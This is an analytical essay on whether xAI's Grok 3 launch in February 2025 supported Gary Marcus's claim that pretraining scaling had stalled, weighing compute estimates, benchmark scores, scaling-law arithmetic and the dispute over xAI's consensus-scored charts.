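# Gary Marcus's claim that Grok 3 showed pretraining scaling had stalled

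## Grok 3's launch and what Marcus wrote about it

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, a large language model that writes text and computer code. Musk called it the smartest AI on Earth. xAI had trained it with at least ten times as much computing power as its predecessor, Grok 2. The release therefore tested an idea that had guided the industry for years, that developers can improve models mainly by making training runs bigger. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, wrote on the night of the launch that Grok 3 was no major leap forward. His own words only partly match the usual summary of his view, which is that Grok 3 barely beat its rivals despite the extra computing power, and that scaling had therefore stalled.

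### Pretraining and scaling laws

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model predicts what comes next in a very large body of text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, and further training shapes how it answers.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave an example in a review of Grok 3 that Mowshowitz (2025) reprinted in *Go Grok Yourself*. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had 1.5 billion parameters and processed roughly 100 billion tokens in training, which comes to about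 10²¹ FLOP. A developer with more compute can train a larger model, use more text, or do both.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a model's prediction error changed as they varied its size, data and compute. The error fell along a power law in each case, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such a formula a scaling law. For compute it is L = (C₀/C)^α, where L is the error, C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^−α. Kaplan's group put α at about 0.05, which means each tenfold increase cuts the error by about 11 percent.

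The formula concerns a model's error at predicting text, and it doesn't guarantee that a model with lower error will be more useful. But for several years models became more useful as their error fell, and developers came to expect this. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport compares pretraining to building a car, with GPT-3 as a sedan and GPT-4, which came from a larger run, as a sports car.

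Late in 2024, people close to the industry began to report that new models were not much better than their predecessors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that companies kept adding chips and "we're not getting the intelligent improvements at all out of it." Amir Efrati, editor of the trade publication The Information, wrote that improvements were slowing in OpenAI's upcoming model, code-named Orion. In November, Marcus cited the two remarks in *CONFIRMED* as proof that language models had reached a point of diminishing returns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same month that there was no wall.

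Developers were meanwhile putting more effort into reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. They train these models with reinforcement learning (RL), which has a model try problems and adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, which uses more test-time compute (compute spent while answering).

### The launch

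Some investors expected Grok 3 to settle whether scaling had stalled. David Friedberg said on the *All-In* podcast that the model "will resolve this question of whether or not we're hitting a wall," according to All-In Predictions (2025), a site that tracks forecasts from the show. They expected this because of xAI's hardware. The company had switched on a computing cluster called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, over the Labor Day weekend of 2024, Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune. The cluster stood in a former Electrolux factory, according to Deseret News (2025).

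Musk raised expectations further in a video call to the World Government Summit in Dubai, saying that in tests so far Grok 3 was outperforming every released model xAI knew of (Shein, 2025, *Grok 3 Launches Today*). On the Saturday before the launch, he promised the "smartest AI on earth" in a post on X, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk's 'Scary Smart' Rival to ChatGPT Releases Monday*.

Elon Musk and three xAI engineers presented Grok 3 in a livestream on the evening of Monday, 17 February 2025. The Japan Times (2025) reported Musk as saying that the model had "more than 10 times" the computing power of its predecessor and had finished pretraining in early January. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a figure of 10 to 15 times the compute of Grok 2 from the same livestream. xAI's charts showed Grok 3 slightly ahead of its competitors in mathematics, science and coding. In live demonstrations,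 it wrote a game combining Tetris and Bejeweled, and created an animation of a flight to Mars and back.

Two days later, xAI published *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), which described a model that answered at once, a reasoning version called Grok 3 (Think), and DeepSearch, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds. xAI now described Grok 3's compute as "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", whereas on the livestream it had compared the compute with Grok 2's.

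### Marcus's posts and essays

Marcus had been making his case for three years by then. On 10 March 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus, challenging the faith in scale. He argued that models got better at predicting words as they scaled, but that this was a poor measure of comprehension. He also argued that scaling laws were "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip production. He thought the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", and pointed to research in which models larger than GPT-3 faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He wanted hybrid systems that would combine neural networks with the explicit manipulation of symbols, as in algebra and ordinary software.

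In that essay, Marcus already claimed both that scale alone will never yield real understanding and that the gains from scale are shrinking. A person could hold either view without the other, but Marcus holds both. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he took credit for the phrase "diminishing returns" and said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary.

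On 12 February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, though many people had been expecting a GPT-5. On 13 February, four days before the Grok 3 launch, Marcus (2025) inferred in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* that Orion had fallen short of what the scaling laws implied. Pure scaling is his term for improving models only by adding data, parameters and compute. The inference was plausible, and a Wall Street Journal report from December that Orion was late and very expensive supported it. But it rested largely on the version number of a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The usual summary also leaves out his concession: "Scaling is useful, but it is not now and never was the whole answer."

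Marcus posted *Grok 3 Hot Take* on the night of the launch, when he had watched the demonstration but had not used the model. He described the demonstration as a copy of many earlier ones. He listed benchmark results "slightly better than before", a lot more training ("apparently 15x the compute used for Grok 2"), a coding demo that did not quite seem to work, and a research tool with a derivative name. He saw "no major leap forward". His only sentence on scaling was "Pure pretraining scaling has clearly failed to produce AGI."

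Marcus posted the same verdict on X as four numbered points, which Mowshowitz reproduced. The X version leaves out the compute figure, so it doesn't compare Grok 3 with Grok 2 or anything else. In a follow-up, Marcus wrote that Karpathy, who had early access, largely agreed with him that Grok 3 was a contender, but not AGI and "not light years ahead of o3", OpenAI's newest reasoning model, which was not yet fully released. But Karpathy emphasized that Grok 3 with reasoning switched on was near OpenAI's strongest models, which he called "quite incredible" for a team that had started about a year before. Mowshowitz thought the two takes were technically compatible but very different in mood. He was also baffled that anyone would hold being "not AGI yet" against a new model.

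The next day, Marcus tried the model himself for a couple of hours and reported the results in *Grok 3 Beta in Shambles* (Marcus, 2025). Grok 3 compared two decimals correctly but mislabelled the parts of a bicycle, and did little better in thinking mode. It also got the day's date wrong, though he noted that other people got better results, as did he on a later try. He asked DeepSearch for major cities west of Denver, and its list omitted Billings, Montana, whose population of 117,116 was above the cutoff of 100,000. When he asked what had happened to Billings, meaning why it was missing from the table, DeepSearch described a recent earthquake there. He could find no record of one. When he challenged it, DeepSearch repeated the claim and treated February 2025 as a date in the future.

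From this he concluded that, although Grok 3 had taken 15 times the compute of Grok 2, "all these kinds of errors feel awfully familiar." These errors are the best evidence he offered from his own testing, and they give his claim some support. If more pretraining cured invented facts, an increase that large should have made them hard to find, and he found one in an afternoon. But his tests can't show how much rarer the errors had become. He didn't report trying the same questions on Grok 2 or a rival model, and a handful of failures is compatible with a large drop in the failure rate.

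Marcus (2025) made the argument most fully in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, published in Fortune on 19 February. He defined his target as the belief that developers could reach AGI "simply by adding more and more data and GPUs", the chips used to train these models. He estimated that about half a trillion dollars had been spent on that premise. He listed five recent "cracks" in it, including the payments company Klarna's retreat from its full commitment to AI and OpenAI's change of plan for GPT-5. Grok 3 came last, introduced with "perhaps most significantly". He repeated his earlier evidence about the 15-fold compute, the earthquake and the bicycle, along with Karpathy's report of occasional stumbles in maths and spelling. The 15-fold figure was the top of the range that xAI's staff had given on the livestream, and Marcus no longer qualified it with "apparently".

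In the same essay, Marcus also wrote, "Merely scaling compute and data is no longer bringing the massive returns it once ..." He said the companies were "making mild improvements" without solving unreliability, hallucination (confident invention) or absurd reasoning. He allowed that test-time compute would help for a while, at least on some kinds of problem, but doubted it would be enough. He used DeepSearch's earthquake error as evidence against pure scaling and, a few paragraphs later, against test-time compute, noting that a test-time-compute system had produced it. The error is hard to use as evidence about pretraining in particular, because DeepSearch is a search agent built on a reasoning model and the error could have arisen at any stage.

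Marcus returned to the subject twice in the last week of February. In *GPT 4.5 is no GPT-5*, he wrote that scaling "just isn't producing the fruit that it once did" and that the latest Claude and Grok releases were not especially impressive. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, he referred in *Hot take* to "the equally underwhelming performance of the similarly massive Grok 3". He ended by saying he had been right all along that pure scaling would "hit a wall, or at least reach a point of massively diminishing returns."

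### The record and the usual summary

The usual summary is that Grok 3 used far more compute than its rivals but was only marginally better, and that scaling had therefore stalled.

The first part of the summary is a reconstruction. Each time Marcus gave a figure for Grok 3 in February 2025, he compared it with Grok 2. xAI made the comparison with other companies' models in its announcement of 19 February, and readers could easily have combined it with Marcus's argument. For example, in a Hacker News thread that includes a comment by bccdee, a commenter other than Marcus complained of "15 times the compute for 5-15% better performance", which is close to the summary.

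The second part of the summary is closer to what Marcus wrote. He used the phrases "slightly better than before", "no major leap forward" and "mild improvements", but never said precisely what Grok 3 was slightly better than. On launch night, "before" seems to mean earlier demonstrations by various companies, and he gave no score for Grok 2 to compare against the 15-fold increase in compute. His sentence closest to the summary came six months later and was about Grok 4. In *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*, a New York Times essay of 3 September 2025, Marcus (2025) wrote that Grok 4 was "only moderately better" than Grok 2, although xAI had given it a hundred times the training.

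The third part combines claims he made on different days. On launch night he claimed that pure pretraining scaling had failed to produce AGI. That would be true even if every tenfold increase in compute had brought a large improvement, as long as the improvements had not yet reached AGI. Two days later he claimed that the returns had shrunk, which requires measuring the rate of progress. "Stalled" goes further than either claim if it means that more compute had stopped helping, and his remark that scaling is useful is evidence against that reading. The summary has some basis, though. He had used the phrase "hit a wall" four days before the launch and used it again ten days after, and journalists took him to be questioning the scaling laws themselves. A Mashable article from that week, which survives as Creative Collaboration's *How Grok 3 compares to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other AI rivals*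 (2025), described him as "skeptical that scaling laws will hold."

Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same launch. In a post that Mowshowitz collected, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote that there was still "some juice" in pretraining, though at great cost. The education company DeepLearning.AI, in *Grok 3 Scales Up*, took the release as a sign that more training compute was still a viable path to more capable models.

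The claim about AGI needs only the observation that Grok 3 was not AGI, which hardly anyone disputed. The claim about shrinking returns, the one that people argue over, needs more. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. xAI trained Grok 3 with far more compute than earlier models had used: 10 to 15 times as much as Grok 2 in Marcus's version, and far more than any rival in the usual summary.
2. Grok 3 was only slightly better than those earlier models.
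3. Therefore adding data and compute to pretraining no longer improves models as much as it once did.

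## How much more compute Grok 3 used and how much better it was

### Compute

xAI has never published Grok 3's training compute in FLOP. It gave only multiples: 10 to 15 times Grok 2's compute on the livestream and, in the written announcement, ten times that of earlier leading models it didn't name. When pretraining ended, Musk had posted that it was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Musk's post is the statement that refers explicitly to pretraining, so a tenfold increase over Grok 2 is the safest figure for an argument about pretraining.

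Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI models, estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. It was the first model in Epoch's data to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch still gave the same estimates in late November 2026. The last column of this table divides Grok 3's figure by each of the others.

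| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis of Epoch's estimate | Grok 3's multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware, training time, statements by xAI and Musk | about 15 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time | about 22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Model size and amount of data | about 12 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | about 12 |
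| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | about 13 |

The third column matters a good deal. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI knew the number of parameters and tokens and could calculate the number of operations from them. When it has to work from hardware instead, it multiplies the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak that large runs reach. Epoch's *Estimation* puts that share at 30 to 50 percent.

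The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Grok 3's compute. Tom's Hardware inferred that xAI had used the roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Colossus. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. If xAI ran the whole cluster for about 120 days, from the start of September 2024 to the start of January 2025, it would have used between 3 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's estimate is inside that range, and ten times Grok 2's compute is at its lower edge. The range is therefore consistent with either of xAI's multiples, though a late start or a partly working cluster would make the smaller one more likely.

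Epoch AI's 15-fold ratio doesn't independently confirm xAI's claim, since Epoch relied partly on statements by xAI and Musk. In its later estimate for Grok 4, Epoch described xAI's public statements as "often vague". Even for the most confident estimates in its database, Epoch allows for an error of a factor of three in either direction.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed too little about GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a direct estimate of their training compute, so Epoch inferred it from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then read off the compute that matched GPT-4o's or Claude's score. Its estimate for each model is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was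 4.6 times the true figure.

This makes part of the comparison circular. If Anthropic got much more out of each operation than other developers did, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score well on little compute. Epoch's method would then overestimate its compute, and Grok 3's true multiple would be higher than 13. If Anthropic were less efficient than other developers, the true multiple would be lower. The two estimates therefore can't be used to show how much performance each company got per unit of compute, because the calculation already assumed an answer. Epoch advises researchers to leave such estimates out of any analysis of benchmarks against compute.

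The one outside check on the Claude figure is a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch used a similar remark about its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to estimate that model's training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the same range holds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 3 used between 5 and 42 times as much compute.

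Epoch gives no compute estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, but judges that its training probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Gemini 2.0 also came closest to Grok 3 among its rivals on two of the tests below. The premise that Grok 3 used more compute is therefore well supported when the comparison is with Grok 2 or GPT-4, likely true for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a guess for Gemini.

### Grok 3 without reasoning

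The closest available measure of what Grok 3's pretraining produced is its test scores with reasoning mode switched off. The measure is imperfect because xAI also trained that version to answer questions after pretraining, and the quality of that training affects the scores. xAI compared this version with four rivals that also answer without a long chain of steps: Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Four of the tests show how much Grok 3's margin varied.

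| Test | What it measures | Grok 3 | Best rival | Lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming problems | 57.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40.2% | 16.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web | 75.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65.0% | 10.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects | 79.9% | Gemini 2.0, 79.1% | 0.8 |
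| SimpleQA | Short factual questions with one right answer | 43.6% | Gemini 2.0, 44.3% | −0.7 |

Grok 3 also scored 52.2 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, while every rival scored below 40 percent. It led by half a point on MMMU, which tests how well models understand images.

"Slightly better" is a fair description of Grok 3's results on MMLU-Pro and MMMU, but it understates the gains on LiveCodeBench and GPQA. On GPQA, Grok 3 got about 30 percent fewer questions wrong than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The SimpleQA result supports Marcus most. SimpleQA tests factual accuracy, which is close to what he complained about, and despite its enormous training run, Grok 3 answered fewer than half the questions correctly and finished just behind Gemini 2.0. But it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 15 points on the same test, and the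 near tie with Gemini can't show how much the extra compute helped, because nobody outside Google knows how much compute Gemini 2.0 took to train.

xAI also reported these numbers itself. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, written the day after the launch, pointed out that companies often pick evaluations that make their models look good. xAI had shown four evaluations, while comparable releases came with 10 to 20.

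Epoch AI later ran its own tests on the version of Grok 3 that xAI released to developers in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Grok 3* reports a GPQA score of 68 percent, about seven points below xAI's figure. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* reports 55 percent for that model, ten points below the score in xAI's table, so Grok 3's lead over Claude was slightly larger in Epoch's testing than in xAI's. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, Grok 3 scored 89 percent and Claude 57 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 50 percent on those problems and 48 percent on GPQA, according to Epoch AI's *Grok-2 (Dec 2024)*, which lists it for comparison.

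Grok 3 compared much less favorably with Claude on other tests in Epoch's results. On Aider Polyglot, which has a model edit code in several programming languages, Grok 3 scored 53 percent to Claude's 52, so its large lead on LiveCodeBench didn't carry over to a different kind of programming. On SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, Grok 3 scored 36 percent to Claude's 41. Someone who used the models mainly to edit code could reasonably have found Grok 3 no better than a model from the previous October, while someone who gave it competition math problems would have seen a large improvement.

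Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single index, with an arbitrary scale on which the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. As of September 2026, Grok 3 had 139.1 points. The best earlier model without reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had 135.8, and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 134.3. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the best models without reasoning gained about six points a year, so Grok 3's lead of 3.3 points was about half a year of progress. The lead is a little uncertain because the 90 percent intervals for Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlap by about a point. Epoch also tested the April version of Grok 3, and xAI had said in February that the model was still in training.

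A half-year lead is real but modest. The premise that Grok 3 was only slightly better than its rivals is therefore defensible as an average, though the gap varied widely between tests.

### Grok 3 (Think) and the cons@64 dispute

xAI's most striking scores came from Grok 3 (Think), its reasoning version: 84.6 percent on GPQA, 79.4 on LiveCodeBench and 93.3 on the 2025 AIME, an exam that had come out a week before. These say little about pretraining by themselves. xAI had added what it called reinforcement learning "at an unprecedented scale", and the model could spend minutes on a question. A better pretrained model may well gain more from that treatment, but the final score doesn't show how much came from which stage.

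xAI's own results for Grok 3 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, illustrate the difficulty. With reasoning on, the mini model scored 80.4 percent on LiveCodeBench, a point more than its larger sibling. On the 2025 AIME, with one attempt per question, it scored 82 to the larger model's 77.3, according to Data Phoenix. If the Think scores mainly reflected the size of the pretraining run, that order would be hard to explain.

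Those single-attempt scores came up in a dispute over xAI's charts. The 93.3 percent was a "cons@64" (consensus at 64) score, which means the model answered each question 64 times and only its most frequent answer counted. This usually raises math scores, because wrong answers tend to vary while correct ones match. A model that answers a question correctly in only 30 of 64 attempts still gets full credit if no wrong answer appears as often.

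An OpenAI employee objected that xAI was comparing this figure with a one-attempt score for o3-mini (high), OpenAI's small reasoning model at its highest effort setting. When both models had one attempt per question, o3-mini (high) scored 86.6 percent, nine points more than Grok 3. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI was only following OpenAI's practice. OpenAI had published consensus scores, but Data Phoenix found the parallel weak because OpenAI had given the extra attempts to its older model. OpenAI's chart showed o3-mini (high) with one attempt per question beating o1 with 64.

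Other participants reasonably argued that even single-attempt scores can't be compared fairly without knowing how much compute each model used per attempt. Interconnects likewise noted that xAI hadn't disclosed what the models in its reasoning charts cost to run. Even so, the single-attempt scores that xAI published contradict its claim to lead on this exam.

### "Smartest AI on Earth"

The best support for Musk's slogan came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. An early version of Grok 3, entered under the codename "chocolate", ranked first in every category with 1402 points. Analytics Vidhya's *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena* gives a margin of error of about seven points either way, based on 7,829 votes. Capacity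 Media's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as Musk’s xAI takes aim at OpenAI* lists the previous leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 1385, GPT-4o at 1377 and o1 at 1353.

In the Elo system, a model that leads another by d points is expected to win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their match-ups. Grok 3 ranked first with a 17-point lead, so users comparing it with the runner-up would have preferred Grok 3 only just over 52 percent of the time. Interconnects rounded the lead to 20 points and put the win rate at 51 percent, though the formula gives about 53 percent for a 20-point lead. Grok 3's 49-point lead over o1 corresponds to a win rate of 57 percent.

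The Arena also measures which answers people like, and that depends only partly on a model's intelligence. Interconnects noted that models that seldom refuse requests do better there, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked low relative to its usefulness. Gemini 2.0 Pro had topped every category a few weeks before Grok 3 did. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recorded that by early April 2025, Gemini 2.5 was first and an updated GPT-4o was second.

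Karpathy based his review, which Marcus cited as support, on about two hours of testing. With reasoning on, Grok 3 answered his question about the board game Settlers of Catan and worked out GPT-2's training compute from its paper, which OpenAI's o1-pro failed to do. It couldn't decode a message hidden in an emoji, which DeepSeek's R1 had once partly decoded. Both Grok 3 and o1-pro failed to invent tricky tic-tac-toe positions. He rated DeepSearch about as good as a similar product from Perplexity and worse than OpenAI's Deep Research, and he found that it made up web addresses. Overall, he put Grok 3 with reasoning at around o1-pro's level and slightly ahead of R1.

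Karpathy also tested Grok 3 without reasoning. In that mode it ranked 9.11 above 9.9, miscounted the L's in "LOLLAPALOOZA" and failed the GPT-2 question, as GPT-4o had. It got all three right when he turned reasoning on. The sample is tiny, but the visible improvement in it came from the reasoning mode. The large pretraining run had left some familiar mistakes in place, which is compatible with Marcus's verdict.

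Other early users disagreed with each other. In *Go Grok Yourself*, Mowshowitz quotes the programmer Victor Taelin calling Grok 3 "the new king" and another user who found it no better than R1 or o1-pro for most purposes. The consensus in a poll he cites was that Grok 3 was mildly below the state of the art. Mowshowitz thought it had clearly exceeded expectations, including his own.

The slogan "smartest AI on Earth" was false on the evidence available in February 2025, because OpenAI had already announced results for o3 that Interconnects judged clearly higher than Grok 3's. xAI left o3 out of the chart on its livestream. It could argue that the public couldn't yet use o3 and that Musk's earlier claim in Dubai had covered only released models, but the slogan had no such limit. At its launch, Grok 3 was probably the best released model that answered without reasoning, and with reasoning it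 was among the best few.

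## Whether a small lead over rivals shows that scaling had weakened

xAI used roughly ten times the usual compute on Grok 3 and got a lead of about half a year over its best rival. That sounds like a poor return. But it counts against scaling only if ten times the compute should have bought more, and only if the gap between Grok 3 and other companies' models measures what the compute did.

### Four meanings of "diminishing returns"

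Critics who said that pretraining had reached diminishing returns could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What Grok 3 could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each extra unit of compute buys less than the one before | Performance at several levels of compute | It fits the claim, but so did earlier models |
| Models improve less than the scaling laws predict | A forecast from smaller training runs, and the large model's actual error | Very little without xAI's internal measurements |
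| More compute brings no improvement | A much larger model, built with the same methods, that is no better | It would have supported the claim by failing to beat Grok 2 |
| Scaling will never produce AGI | Failures that persist at any size, or an argument about what pretraining can't teach | Only that this much compute wasn't enough |

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objected to loose use of the phrase "diminishing returns" in November 2024. The economist Scott Sumner had argued on the blog Econlib that feeding models more data must bring less and less. Gwern replied in the comments that "the returns have always diminished, right from the start," and that developers had measured this decline in detail and designed their models around it. The rumors about disappointing new models mattered, he wrote, only because they suggested a problem beyond the predicted decline. A one-line note on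 his website, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, likewise defines the term as doing worse than expected from the known power laws.

Gwern also listed ways a large run could disappoint. It might break down during training, or produce a model that predicts text worse than planned. The model might predict text as well as planned but do no better on tests like GPQA, or do better on tests without users finding it more useful. Outsiders could see Grok 3's test scores and users' opinions of it, but xAI did not give its prediction error in the announcement. Even a known shortfall in prediction would have been ambiguous. In a forum discussion started by Lang, a commenter pointed out that when results depart from a scaling law, the developer has often just chosen a training setting badly.

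Marcus used the idea in more than one sense. He used it in Gwern's sense when he claimed that OpenAI's Orion had fallen short of what the scaling laws implied. About Grok 3 he wrote only that scaling no longer brought "massive returns", which could be true of a model exactly on the predicted curve. In his Communications of the ACM interview with Hoffmann, *‘Not on the Best Path’*, he connected diminishing returns with the failure to reach AGI.

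### What the power law predicts

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a power law under which ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. Fifteen times the compute, the top of the range xAI gave on its livestream, cuts it by about 13 percent, because 15^−0.05 ≈ 0.87. Both figures assume that the developer chooses the model's size well and has enough data.

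The long argument over whether Grok 3 had 10 or 15 times Grok 2's compute therefore concerns a difference of about two percentage points in error. A second tenfold increase would require ten times as much additional compute as the first and would cut the error by slightly less, measured against the starting level. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that doubling the model's size or its data, the formula's other inputs, lowers the error by only a few percent.

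These numbers illustrate the law and are not a forecast for Grok 3. The largest model in the 2020 experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, the same as GPT-2, and training Grok 3 took at least tens of thousands of times as much compute as training GPT-2. Kaplan's group saw no departure from the trend at the largest scales they measured, but wrote that it must eventually flatten.

Neither percentage measures how much more useful the larger model becomes. The error is an average over all the tokens in a text, so it includes slightly better guesses at commas along with correct steps in a proof. To forecast test scores, a developer has to measure more than this error. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did it. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and worked out how the probability they gave to correct test answers changed with compute. It then fitted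 an S-shaped curve relating that probability to the share of questions a model gets right. A small fall in error on the steep middle part of the curve raises the score more than a large fall on the flat ends.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated how compute affected MMLU-Pro scores across 809 models. After adjusting for developer and release date, it found that ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2 on average. That would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent, but a score of 80 percent to only 90 percent.

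The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the scaling laws were never as impressive as their reputation. He defines accuracy as one divided by the error. Accuracy then grows as the twentieth root of compute, so the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy:

C = k·a²⁰

Here C is compute, a is accuracy and k is a constant. Doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. This is hard to see on the usual graphs because both axes are logarithmic. Better algorithms lower k, by a factor of about three a year on the estimates Ord uses, but do not change the exponent. He calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

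Ord thinks the companies' spending could still be worthwhile, because the value of a better model might grow much faster than its accuracy. He thinks a system able to do half of all human work would repay an enormous training bill. His measure of accuracy is debatable. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can eliminate all its error, and an 11 percent cut could be a large share of the error that a model could still eliminate.

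His figures do help explain why Grok 3 felt like a letdown. GPT-3 used about 70 times GPT-2's compute, and GPT-4 used about 70 times GPT-3's. By the 2020 formula, each of those steps would cut the error by about 19 percent, compared with 11 to 13 percent for the step from Grok 2 to Grok 3. Anyone who hoped for another leap of that size was hoping for more than the formula predicted. Before Grok 3 existed, Gwern wrote that subtle and possibly disappointing gains would be no surprise if the next model had only ten times GPT-4's compute.

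### Holding the developer fixed

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI himself raised a comparison that is harder to dismiss. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3 seemed much smaller than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although the compute differed by roughly a factor of ten in each pair. This suggests that the returns to compute shrank between 2023 and 2025.

Erdil's answer was that xAI was behind in algorithmic efficiency, meaning the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If Anthropic got three times as much out of each operation as xAI did, Grok 3's tenfold compute advantage would be worth only about a threefold one. Erdil thought this also explained why Grok 2 hadn't been a leading model despite using about as much compute as GPT-4. To isolate the effect of scaling, he argued, one should compare a small and a large model from the same company. OpenAI made both GPT-3.5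 and GPT-4, but Grok 3 and Claude came from different companies.

xAI published scores for both of its models on three of the same tests, the earlier ones in xAI's *Grok-2 Beta Release*. Epoch AI also tested later versions of both. The last column gives the fall in the share of questions each model got wrong.

| Test | Tester | Grok 2 | Grok 3 | Fall in wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
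| GPQA | xAI | 56.0% | 75.4% | 44% |
| MMMU | xAI | 66.1% | 73.2% | 21% |
| MMLU-Pro | xAI | 75.5% | 79.9% | 18% |
| MATH, hardest problems | Epoch AI | 64% | 89% | 69% |
| GPQA | Epoch AI | 54% | 68% | 30% |
| SimpleBench | Epoch AI | 23% | 36% | 17% |

Erdil called the differences "massive", which is a fair description for competition mathematics and graduate-level science but an overstatement for the rest. On SimpleBench, Grok 3 trailed Claude but scored 13 points higher than Grok 2, so the choice of comparison matters a lot. On Epoch's combined index, Grok 2 has 130 points and Grok 3 has 138, a point less than in the September 2026 data. Epoch AI found that leading models without reasoning gained six points a year. At that rate, the eight-point gain equals about 16 months of progress, though xAI released the two versions four months apart.

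MMLU-Pro provides the strongest evidence for Marcus's claim. By the average that Mertens and colleagues found, ten times the compute should have raised Grok 2's score from 75.5 percent to about 87 percent, but Grok 3 scored 79.9 percent. A single model can fall short of an average for many reasons, and most of the 809 models behind that average were far smaller than either Grok. Still, Grok 3 gained much less on this test than expected for its compute.

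Erdil's argument depends on the premise that xAI lagged, but xAI was probably no less efficient than Meta, even if it trailed Anthropic. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute is unusually well established, used slightly more compute than Grok 2 on Epoch's estimates. Yet in xAI's release table, Grok 2 beat it by 56.0 to 51.1 percent on GPQA and by 75.5 to 73.3 percent on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 405B is therefore also a fair comparison for Grok 3, which used about 12 times as much compute and scored 24 points higher on GPQA. This supports Erdil's conclusion without relying on his premise that xAI lagged.

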